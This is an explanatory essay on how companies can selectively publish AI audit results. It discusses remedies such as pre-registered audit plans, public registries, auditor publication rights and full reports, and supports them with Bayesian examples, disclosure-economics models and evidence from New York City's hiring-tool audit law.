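# Pre-Registered Plans and Public Registries as Remedies for Selective Disclosure of AI Audits

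## What is selective disclosure of an AI audit, and which remedies are proposed?

An AI audit is a structured assessment of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against stated criteria, and it ends in a conclusion meant for others to rely on. The auditor is the person or organisation that carries out the audit, and the auditee is the company whose system or practices the auditor examines. The auditee often chooses and pays the auditor and gets the report first, so it can see the result before deciding whether to show it to anyone else.

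Selective disclosure means publishing some audits or results and withholding others according to how they turned out. If favourable results are more likely to be published, the public record misleads even when every published document is accurate. Researchers call this distortion publication bias. Four proposed remedies would take the choice of what to publish away from the auditee in advance: audit plans registered before testing, mandatory public registries of audits, contract terms that let auditors publish without the auditee's consent, and disclosure of the full report.

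### Who audits, who pays and who reads

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sorts audits by who performs them. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contractual partner checks it, as when a public body tests software for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent organisation checks it, though that organisation may still be working for the company. For example, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled the audit's scope and handled the publicity. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

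Audits of the leading AI developers are mostly voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says developers may arrange outside assessments at the times and depths they judge most informative. But New York City already requires audits of AI hiring tools, and an Illinois law passed in July 2026 requires leading developers to undergo independent audits every year. The Illinois audits will check each company against its own published safety framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

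*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) loosely estimates that a fairly light audit of a frontier company, meaning one that builds the most capable systems, costs $300,000 to $600,000. An audit that relies mainly on evidence the auditors gather themselves might cost $1 million or more. The audited company usually pays. METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, is an exception because it relies on donations, although AI companies give it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they meter use. Customers, investors, insurers and policymakers read audits, which are valuable to them because few could examine the system themselves.

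Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a property of an AI system or of the organisation running it, and "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true. An audit can include both, and it also requires a judgement. For example, a benchmark is a fixed set of problems that yields a score, and the auditor has to decide whether that score, together with the other evidence, means that the company has met the standard. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Audit Cards*. They treat the audit as the formal process, which draws on particular procedures such as benchmarks or red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as a hostile user would. One audit can therefore produce many numbers, and somebody has to choose which of them to publish.

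### Four points at which results can drop out

A company can selectively disclose an AI audit without lying. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) treats this as the simplest kind of "cosmetic compliance", in which a company keeps up an appearance of good faith. Another term is "audit-washing", which *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) connects with assurances that nobody outside the company can check.

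Results can go missing at four points between the start of an audit and the public.

A company can conceal that an audit took place, which leaves outsiders with no reason to ask for the result. For example, it might commission an audit of its chatbot, learn that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and publish only the true statement that it works with independent experts. Current practice makes this easy. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, and that developers' published accounts of their tests sometimes omit the evaluators' names.

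A vendor can disclose selectively by choosing which of several audits to publish. Suppose it hires three firms to audit its hiring software, and two find that the software marks down older applicants. The vendor publishes only the third firm's report, which accurately describes tests that showed no such pattern. Readers see one clean audit and can't tell how many others there were. A company can get a similar effect for less money by learning which auditors are lenient and hiring them. Raji and colleagues cite a study of car emissions testing, which found that owners were less likely to return to stations that had given their vehicles unfavourable reports.

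An audit report can be selective in which measures it includes. For example, an auditor may test a face-recognition system for errors by sex, age and skin colour, but the published report gives correct figures for sex and age only. Replacing the planned main measure with another without disclosing the change is called outcome switching. The auditee may ask for the change, but an auditor can also make it alone, perhaps innocently, after noticing which results look most interesting.

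A company can disclose an audit selectively by publishing a summary that is accurate but incomplete. For example, if an auditor finds that a model's safeguards stopped ordinary users but failed against skilled attackers, the summary might report only the finding about ordinary users. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study of audits in which outsiders work inside a company with employee-like access, distinguishes four levels of disclosure: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. It warns that a bare statement could create a false sense of security if people took participation as proof of good practice. From 2028, the Illinois law will require the third level, a "high-level summary" on the company's website within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations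 on Frontier AI Systems*.

Most readers of the published reports could not tell if someone had hidden a bad result. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems, from developers and outside organisations, giving 0 for no information on a topic, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 0.15 for how the company chose and paid the auditors, and 0.35 for the access and resources the auditors had. These scores measure only how thorough the reporting was, so they are not evidence that anyone hid a bad result.

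Two other problems resemble selective disclosure but need different remedies. First, a company may withhold evidence from the auditor, who then honestly publishes a complete report with a wrong conclusion. To detect this, Brundage and colleagues propose randomly sampling internal logs and checking how the company used its computing power. Second, a company may never commission an audit. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good findings, which would skew the record even if every report were published.

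### What each remedy would close

Much of the current policy debate concerns who should assess AI systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, describes proposals for private certifiers, a single testing body and government approval before release. It also warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. The four remedies here address the narrower problem of how audit findings reach the public, and they would be needed whoever did the assessing.

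Pre-registration means filing a time-stamped audit plan with an outside party before anyone knows the results. The plan specifies the version of the system, the questions, the tests, the measures, the pass criteria and the reporting date. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration because conclusions then come from tests the auditors chose in advance and cannot be rationalisations of early findings. Readers can compare the report with the plan to see what changed. Departures from the plan are acceptable if the auditor discloses and explains them. But registering a plan does not compel anyone to publish the report, and without a report readers have nothing to compare with the plan. A company that dislikes scrutiny can also choose not to register a plan.

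A mandatory audit registry addresses that last weakness. It is a public list with an entry for each audit, created when the audit begins and showing whether the result has arrived. Raji and colleagues proposed a database of all audit results, open to the public or to vetted applicants in summary form, partly to get around nondisclosure agreements and companies' review of reports before publication. Their proposal concentrates on finished reports, but an abandoned or buried audit will appear in the registry only if its entry is created before the result exists. In comments to the US telecommunications agency NTIA, the accounting firm PwC suggested a related rule, under which companies would have to disclose third-party assurance or explain that no accountability work has taken place. A company that said nothing would be breaking this rule, whereas today its silence doesn't show whether any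 such work was done.

The third remedy, a publication right, is a contract term that lets the auditor publish findings without the auditee's consent. The pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came close to this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information, and none of them had the right to approve the public report. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, in which METR had to submit certain reports for review and approval. Yet any company could leave silently until it had approved the use of its information, and could redact what it had supplied. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR said it made such concessions because its work depends on good relations with the companies. A publication right protects only auditors who want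 to publish, and it provides no information about audits by other auditors.

The fourth remedy is to disclose the full report, so that the company cannot publish only the flattering parts. Proposals differ on how much to make public. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least quarterly, with a narrow right for the developer to redact sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues would give the complete report to the company's board and relevant executives, and sometimes to regulators, and give the public a summary that the auditor attests is fair. Under either proposal, the rule applies only to audits that are published, and even a full report will omit any measure the auditor dropped before writing it.

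| Remedy | Is the audit on record? | Which audits come out? | Which measures appear? | How much of the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered plan | Open if registration is voluntary | Open | Closed, once a report appears | Open |
| Mandatory registry | Closed | Partly closed: missing results show | Open | Open |
| Publication right | Partly closed: one auditor's work only | Partly closed: one auditor's work only | Partly closed: the auditor can still select | Closed, if the auditor uses the right |
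| Full report | Open | Open | Partly closed: shows only what the auditor wrote up | Closed |

"Closed" here assumes that people obey the rule. A registry that nobody polices would leave its whole row open.

### Committing before the result is known

These remedies differ from ordinary openness because the company commits to publishing an audit before it knows the result. A company that signs a contract in January to publish an audit due in May must publish the report whether it helps or hurts. If the company instead promises transparency after reading the report, the promise may be sincere, and the public does learn something real about that audit. But companies with bad reports have every reason to keep quiet, so these later promises will come disproportionately from companies with good news.

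Signing an agreement before an audit does not prevent selective disclosure if the agreement lets the company decide what to disclose after the results are in. Two sets of terms leave companies such a choice. Charnock and colleagues describe an exit clause under which the developer could block publication of the findings but would still have to disclose the review's purpose and dates. METR's pilot had roughly the opposite arrangement, in which a company could be left out of the record but could not block the report.

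It also matters who can enforce a company's commitments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that a developer could redact material such as trade secrets or security details from an outside team's report, but could not remove findings merely because they were unfavourable. This rule is set in advance, but as long as it is only a public statement, the company can drop it and face some embarrassment. A contract would let the auditor enforce the rule, and a statute would let a regulator do so.

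Clinical trials are the usual model for such commitments because a drug company, like an auditee, often pays for the test of its own product and has a stake in which results appear. Medicine has also had registration and reporting rules for about two decades, long enough for researchers to measure their effects.

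## How far can hiding some audits mislead a reader?

A published pass is weaker evidence if the company could have hidden a failure, and a made-up example shows how much weaker. Suppose half of the hiring systems on sale are sound, meaning that they meet some standard of fairness. A sound system passes an audit with probability 0.9, and an unsound one passes with probability 0.3. An employer thinking of buying a system wants to know how likely it is to be sound, given what the vendor has published.

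### One pass out of how many?

Suppose 1,000 of these systems are sound and 1,000 are unsound. If every vendor commissions one audit and must publish the result, 900 sound systems and 300 unsound ones pass. A system with a published pass therefore has a 900 in 1,200 chance of being sound, or 0.75. The other 100 sound systems and 700 unsound ones fail, so a system with a published failure has a 0.125 chance of being sound.

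Now suppose each vendor can buy up to three audits from different auditors, stops at the first pass, and publishes only that pass. Most of the sound systems that failed at first will pass on a second try, but so will 210 of the unsound ones.

| When the vendor got its pass | Sound systems | Unsound systems | Chance that the system is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first audit | 900 | 300 | 0.75 |
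| On the second, after one failure | 90 | 210 | 0.30 |
| On the third, after two failures | 9 | 147 | 0.06 |
| All published passes | 999 | 657 | 0.60 |

The employer sees one accurate report of a pass in every case. If it assumes that the vendor commissioned only one audit, it will think that one in four of these systems is unsound, when the true figure is about two in five. If it learned that this vendor's record was one pass and two failures, it should lower its estimate of the probability that the system is sound to about 0.06.

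With up to ten audits, nearly every sound system gets a pass, but so do about 972 of the 1,000 unsound ones. A system with a published pass then has about a 0.51 chance of being sound, barely above the 0.50 that the employer would have assumed with no audit. Most of the drop comes from the first two extra audits, which lower the figure by about 0.15, while the next seven lower it by less than 0.10 in total. This matters because audits can be expensive. At the prices that Brundage and colleagues estimated, ten light audits of a frontier company would cost $3 million to $6 million.

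For the general case, let *p* be the share of systems that are sound, *a* the chance that a sound system passes, *b* the chance that an unsound one passes, and *n* the number of audits a vendor is willing to buy. The vendor can publish a pass unless all *n* audits fail, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

P(sound, given a published pass) = *p*[1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ] / { *p*[1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ] + (1 − *p*)[1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ] }

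As *n* grows, both terms in square brackets approach 1, so the answer falls back toward *p*. The result is the same whether the vendor stops at its first pass or buys all *n* audits and publishes one that passed. Similar arithmetic applies within a single audit if the auditor can choose among several measures after seeing the results.

A complete record is easier to evaluate using odds, the chance that the system is sound divided by the chance that it isn't. In the example, the odds start at 1. Each pass multiplies them by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.7 = 1/7. One pass and two failures therefore give odds of 3/49, or a probability of about 0.06 that the system is sound. Failures, which a vendor would hide, are more informative than passes in this example.

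### When audits are correlated

The formula assumes that audits are independent given whether the system is sound, so one auditor's mistake doesn't make another auditor more likely to make the same one. Real auditors may run the same benchmarks or rely on the same documents from the company, and so make the same mistakes. If their results always agreed, a system that failed one audit would fail them all, and buying more audits wouldn't help the vendor get a pass. The probability that a system with a published pass is sound would then be 0.75, however many audits the vendor had bought.

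Most cases probably fall between full repetition and full independence. Suppose that half the time the later audits repeat the first result, and half the time they are independent. With up to three audits, a system with a published pass then has a 0.66 chance of being sound, compared with 0.60 under full independence. The general formula replaces (1 − *a*)ⁿ and (1 − *b*)ⁿ with the actual probabilities that a sound system and an unsound system, respectively, fail all *n* audits.

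When audits are correlated, a vendor gains less by commissioning them until one passes and hiding the failures, but readers also learn less from a complete record. When a complete record shows three passes out of three, the chance that the system is sound rises to 0.96 if the audits are independent, to 0.83 in the half-and-half case, and only to 0.75 if the auditors always agree.

### Discounting every pass

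A wary employer could allow for hidden failures by treating each pass as worth 0.60. Investors in corporate bonds seem to do something similar. Issuers pay agencies to rate their bonds, and *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (2019) found that new bonds were more likely to carry ratings from agencies biased in the issuer's favour. Issuers also often delayed worse ratings until after the sale. Bonds with inflated ratings defaulted more often, but investors weren't simply fooled, because they demanded higher yields on those bonds.

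But discounting every published pass equally is inaccurate. Of the 1,656 published passes in the table, 1,200 come from systems that passed first time and warrant a confidence of 0.75, while the other 456 warrant 0.30 or less. A reader who assigns 0.60 to all of them is right on average, but overrates the 456 and underrates the systems that passed first time because other vendors concealed audits.

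Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, reach a similar conclusion in a model of the ratings market. The investors in the model are fully rational and know that issuers may hide ratings, so they pay prices that are correct on average. But the published ratings are noisier than the full set, so some issuers can sell investors a project that loses money.

### Why silence should give a company away

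According to a well-known argument, readers can defeat selective disclosure by assuming the worst. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a seller whose box holds anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six", the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Since buyers will pay only for what the seller has guaranteed, the seller does best to give the exact number.

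The same reasoning works for audits, and it is easier to follow with scores than with passes and failures. Suppose that five vendors have scored 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and that everyone knows each has had one audit. If all five kept quiet, readers would expect the average, 60, from each. The vendors with 80 and 100 scored above that, so they publish. Readers now expect 40 from the remaining three, so the vendor with 60 publishes. The average of the last two is 30, so the vendor with 40 publishes too. Only the vendor with 20 is left, and readers can work out its score even if it stays silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

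Unravelling would also solve the problem in the pass-or-fail example if every vendor had one audit and everyone knew it. Vendors that passed would say so, and readers would take silence to mean failure. Readers would then put the chance of soundness at 0.125, the same as if the vendor had published the failure, so the vendor would gain nothing by hiding it.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves a more general version. In it, a salesman has *N* pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. If the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, the salesman's best strategy is to report everything that matters to the sale.

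Both results depend on what the audience knows. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom points out that his proof in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests studying a case in which the buyer can't verify how many pieces of data exist, but doesn't do so himself. Readers of AI audits are usually in that position, since a company can keep an audit's existence confidential.

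### Why silence often works

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. One answer is that investors may not know whether the manager has a forecast to release. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, analyse this uncertainty further. When a manager says nothing, investors can't tell whether the manager has bad news or no information, so unravelling stops partway and managers with bad enough news stay quiet.

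Suppose 20% of the 2,000 vendors in the earlier example commission one audit each, with sound and unsound systems equally likely to be audited. Of the 400 audited systems, 180 sound ones and 60 unsound ones pass, and their vendors publish the results. The 160 vendors whose systems failed publish nothing, and neither do the 1,600 that never commissioned an audit. Of these 1,760 vendors, 820 have sound systems, so a reader who sees no published audit should put the chance that a system is sound at about 0.47. Hiding a failed audit therefore lowers the reader's estimate only slightly from the initial 0.50, while publishing it would lower it to 0.125.

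If *q* is the share of vendors that commission an audit, the chance that a silent vendor's system is sound is *p*(1 − *aq*) / [*p*(1 − *aq*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *bq*)].

| Share of vendors known to commission an audit | Chance that a silent vendor's system is sound |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.39 |
| 90% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.125 |

Even if nine in ten vendors have an audit, a vendor with a failed one still gains something by staying silent, because readers can't rule out that it was never audited.

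If only 20% of vendors have had an audit and each of the five scores is equally common, readers expect a score of about 57 from a silent vendor, because most silent vendors are unaudited. Vendors that score 60 or more therefore publish. Those that score 20 or 40 stay silent, and readers can't tell them from unaudited vendors. A vendor with 40 has reason to publish only once more than five in six vendors have had an audit. A later paper, Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found the same tendency in a model of investors bidding for a firm: the more likely investors are to learn whether the firm has received information, the worse the news it will disclose.

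Jung and Kwon also describe one way hidden results can surface. If investors learn bad news from another source and assume the worst, a manager whose withheld information is less bad than they now fear has a reason to release it. Releasing it reveals that the company had it all along. Similarly, a vendor might release a mediocre year-old audit after a newspaper accuses its hiring software of discrimination. Only then would readers learn that the vendor had withheld the result.

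### What a list of started audits adds

A registry of started audits removes the uncertainty this kind of hiding depends on. In the example with 20% of vendors audited, it would divide the 1,760 silent vendors into two groups. The 1,600 without an entry have had no audit, so readers should keep their estimate for each at 0.50. The 160 with an entry but no result after the due date have failed, so readers can identify them even though none has posted its result, and should lower their estimate for each to 0.125.

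A registry helps more when vendors can buy several audits. An employer that sees one published pass, and knows only that the vendor could have bought up to three audits, puts the chance that the system is sound at 0.60. If the registry shows three entries, one pass and two overdue results, the employer can infer that the other two audits failed and lower its estimate to 0.06.

This should also change what vendors do. A vendor with a failed audit no longer gains by keeping quiet, and one with a middling score has a reason to publish it so that readers don't assume something worse. Sangiorgi and Spatt find this effect of disclosure in a model where an issuer can buy ratings from two agencies and choose which to publish. The issuer publishes all its ratings when investors know which ones it bought, but may buy two and publish only the better one when its contacts with the agencies are secret.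 Secrecy can also hurt the issuer. Because it can't convince investors that it bought only one rating, it buys more than it needs unless the fees are high enough to stop it. An honest AI company might therefore welcome a registry, which would let it prove that its one good audit was its only audit.

Sangiorgi and Spatt conclude that issuers should have to disclose the preliminary ratings they receive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed such a rule in 2009 but didn't adopt it. Its later rules require disclosure only once an issuer has decided to buy and publish a rating.

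A missing result is weaker evidence that a system is unsound if audits often stop for innocent reasons, such as a vendor withdrawing the product. Suppose one in five registered audits ends this way, whether or not the system is sound. The chance that a system with an overdue result is sound is then about 0.27 instead of 0.125, so a registry is more informative if vendors have to explain why an audit stopped. The calculation also treats the number of audits as fixed, though some models predict that compulsory disclosure would discourage testing.

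### Do people draw the right inference from silence?

Unravelling requires readers to assume the worst when a sender says nothing, and experiments suggest that many people aren't suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a two-player laboratory game. The sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either reports it truthfully or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, and senders earn more for higher guesses, whatever the number is. Both players know that the sender has seen a number, which removes the uncertainty described by Dye and by Jung and Kwon. If unravelling worked, senders would report every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 when the sender said nothing. A receiver who inferred nothing from silence would guess 3, the average.

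In Jin and colleagues' experiment, senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Senders who said they expected receivers to guess generously withheld more, and senders' expectations were right on average. Without repeated feedback on their guesses, many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld numbers. Employers and members of the public who read AI audits may get even less feedback, since they seldom learn what an unpublished audit found.

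This weakens the case for a registry that only lists started audits, because readers could know that a result exists and still give its owner too much credit. Such a registry could still help, since without it readers wouldn't know that the result exists. Professional buyers may also do better than laboratory volunteers, as the bond investors did.

Choosing the best of several results is a separate problem from silence. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that studied both. Each sender saw the true state of affairs and noisy signals about it. The sender could show the receiver at most one or at most three signals, and the number available was equal to that limit, 10, or 50. A sender who could show one signal out of 50 was in much the same position as a vendor that can publish only one of its 50 audits.

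As the pool grew, senders showed better signals and receivers trusted them less, as the theory predicts. But receivers remained too optimistic. Their mistakes were about the same size whether the sender had withheld signals or picked the best from a larger pool. Picking did more harm overall because it was far more common. A minority of senders held back their best signals when these would have misled the receiver, so some companies may be more candid than assumed in the arithmetic. However, Farina and colleagues told receivers how many signals the sender had. Readers of AI audits rarely know that number, so they may well do worse.

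Forcing senders to show their full quota of signals does little when the pool is large, because senders in the experiment were already filling the quota with their best signals. A law requiring each AI company to publish one audit a year would have the same weakness if the company could commission several and choose which to publish.

Disclosing one thing may not make people more suspicious about another, either. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports a related experiment in which some senders could disclose one attribute and others could disclose two. Senders with two attributes disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected that revealing only one would make receivers suspicious of the other, but receivers did not become more suspicious. A company that publishes a good audit of its model's cybersecurity but withholds its audit for bias might therefore avoid the questions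 readers should ask about the bias audit.

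## What evidence is there that AI audit results are withheld?

A hidden audit leaves little trace, so researchers mostly work from what companies publish. In a few cases the evidence is direct, because somebody saw an audit that the company then kept from the public or took down. More often, the only evidence is that the published results look better than expected if companies published every result. Sometimes information is missing, which may have nothing to do with what an audit found. The best-studied case is a New York City law on hiring software, because it requires companies to publish their audits and researchers could look for them.

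### What New York City requires

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers automated employment decision tools, software that scores, ranks or screens people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

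The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a convention called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing that figure.

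According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), New York City's law applies if an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. Two employers can therefore use the same software in different ways, with only one of them needing an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and a job seeker has no formal way to challenge that decision.

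Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't say whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting, but a single violation fined at the top rate every day for a year would cost $547,500. DCWP relies mostly on complaints to find violations. It tells people on its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that they can report an employer that used a tool without the required audit, though a rejected applicant may not know that the employer used a tool. The city keeps no central collection of audits, so readers have to search employers' websites one by one.

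### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes how 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched for the audits in the autumn of 2023, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, looking at its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked what the students had found and counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both documents in a form that met the researchers' understanding of the law.

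Most of these employers came from lists of firms that hire Cornell graduates or take many interns, so they weren't a random sample of the city's employers. About a third had no New York opening at the time. The researchers also included some employers whose audits they had already found, which would tend to raise the publication rate. Even so, only 14 of the 267 employers with New York openings, or 5%, had posted an audit report.

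Wright and colleagues say the data can't establish that the other 95% broke the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the report somewhere that a student wouldn't find in half an hour. Only some of the missing reports, perhaps very few, would come from employers that had an audit and chose not to publish it.

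Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, when outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that has not published a report is breaking the law or had no duty to report. The same uncertainty lets managers stay silent in Dye's model.

To estimate how many audits were hidden, the researchers would have needed to know how many of the 391 employers had commissioned one. The students would have found the same 18 reports whether 20 employers had audits and hid two of them or 200 had audits and hid 182.

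Asking employers didn't settle the matter either. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, emailed them on the researchers' behalf and got 26 replies, which included two audit reports that the students had missed. Twenty-three of the employers said that the law didn't apply to them. One company said that it used these tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for New York jobs, which is a lawful reason to have no audit but one that its website didn't mention.

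### Clients who paid for an audit and did not post it

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other practitioners between July and December 2023. Wright and colleagues report that several audit providers interviewed said they had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results.

Interviews with auditors are the most direct evidence from New York that employers withhold audits, because the auditors dealt with those clients themselves. But the published accounts don't include the number of such clients or the findings of the unposted audits. Not every known auditor agreed to an interview, and those who did might remember the clients who surprised them better than the ones who posted a report as required. The interviews can therefore establish that withholding happened, but not how common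 it was.

Employers with bad results have an obvious motive to withhold them. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case, which might cost far more than the city's fine. But an unposted audit doesn't necessarily have bad results. A ratio above 0.8 isn't a complete defence, so a cautious lawyer might advise a client to keep even a good audit private. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside counsel review their existing audits under legal privilege.

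Employers can also lawfully withhold a bad audit. Local Law 144 restricts the use of a tool, so an employer that gets a poor result and stops using the tool no longer needs to publish anything. Dropping the tool may be good for its applicants, but other employers may use the same software, and neither they nor their applicants will learn from the audit.

One employer posted an audit report with impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, then took it down before the Cornell study began. Other researchers had archived a copy. The reason for the removal is unknown. The employer didn't answer Wright and colleagues' questions, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

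Auditors also described ways a result could be skewed before anyone wrote a report. City guidance gives them wide discretion over which data to use, and one told Groves and colleagues that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that the firm would never do so. Another said that some clients shared little data until early results showed a problem, then gave full access. The extra data may well correct a mistake, but if clients provide it only when the first result looks bad, mistakes in their favour will remain and the published audits will look too good, even if nobody intends to deceive.

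### Do the published audits look too good?

Without duplicates, the 18 reports in the Cornell study came to 13, which contained 386 impact ratios. Nine of those ratios were below 0.8. (Wright and colleagues also say that 96% were above 0.8, slightly less than those counts imply.) Yet auditors in the interviews said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues think the gap is consistent with publication bias, with employers more willing to post good audits than bad ones, but they acknowledge that their data can't prove it.

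This pattern looks less striking in a larger collection of reports. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues gathered 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. These contained 116 audits, because some reports covered several tools or jobs. Of those audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

The two findings are compatible because one is a share of ratios and the other is a share of audits. The 13 Cornell reports had about 30 ratios each, so the nine low ones could have been spread over nine reports. Almost every audit need not be clean, therefore, for about 98% of ratios to be above 0.8. About half of the published audits in the larger collection contain at least one warning sign. Employers do publish unflattering numbers, so any withholding must be partial.

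How much the results affected publication depends on the share of all audits, published or not, that had a ratio below 0.8, which nobody knows. Among published audits, the share was 53%. If the share among all audits were 60%, employers would have posted the audits with low ratios about three-quarters as often as the others. If it were 80%, they would have posted them only 28% as often. If it were 53%, the results would have made no difference to what got published. The auditors' impression that "many, if not the majority" of tools fall short is compatible with all three.

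Some of the published record may look favourable because the rules allow auditors to omit certain results, even when the employer isn't hiding anything. The city lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, since ratios from a handful of people are unreliable. The Cornell researchers found that reports omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

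Applicants who don't state their race or sex leave a bigger gap. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for well over half. The researchers calculated how low each ratio could be if everyone of unknown background belonged to the group in question. On that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. These calculations show how little some audits establish, but they aren't evidence of withholding, because the employer may not have the missing information either.

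Other features of the collection are more suspicious. One auditor's reports stated whether a tool had "passed" various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published report from that auditor in which a tool had failed any of them. Perhaps every tool passed, clients fixed problems before the final report, or clients whose tools failed withheld their reports. An outsider can't tell which from the published reports alone.

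The law requires a new audit every year that a tool stays in use, but the researchers could match only 13 of the 25 reports they found from 2023 to a report from 2024. An employer might have skipped the second audit, or done it and withheld the result because it disliked it. It might equally have stopped using the tool, or posted the new report where the researchers didn't look. The search also ended in early November 2024, before audits from late 2023 were a year old.

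Even a published audit may not stay available. Some employers and auditors erased an old report by posting the new one at the same web address. Another report disappeared while the researchers were still checking their data, and they had to drop it from the study because they hadn't saved a proper copy. Replacing last year's file is normal website maintenance and is probably innocent in most cases, but readers then can't compare two years' results unless somebody archived the first.

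The number of published reports also overstates how much independent evidence there is. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports on HireVue's tools posted by the airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington appeared to contain results from the same analysis. The city allows employers to pool their data, so this may be proper. But a job seeker who read all four reports might think that four separate audits had reached similar conclusions.

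### What enforcement has found

A regulator that can demand documents could find out which employers have unpublished audits, but so far New York's regulator, DCWP, hasn't done so on any scale. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint. But according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the New York State Comptroller, whose office reviews how public bodies perform, took the position in December 2025 that the law permits proactive enforcement and DCWP rarely attempts it. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

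The Comptroller's review covered July 2023 to June 2025 and found that complaints often failed to reach the agency. Staff posed as members of the public and called the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. We therefore can't infer much from the small number of complaints about how many employers comply.

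The Comptroller's staff also rechecked DCWP's work on 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem in their audits, while the staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how the companies posted the results. DCWP had taken the companies' names from the Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union research, and all 32 had published an audit. The comparison therefore shows that DCWP missed defects in public documents, but not how many other companies had an audit and published nothing.

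DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and missed renewals could explain some of the missing 2024 reports. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, and a hidden audit would usually be one of these.

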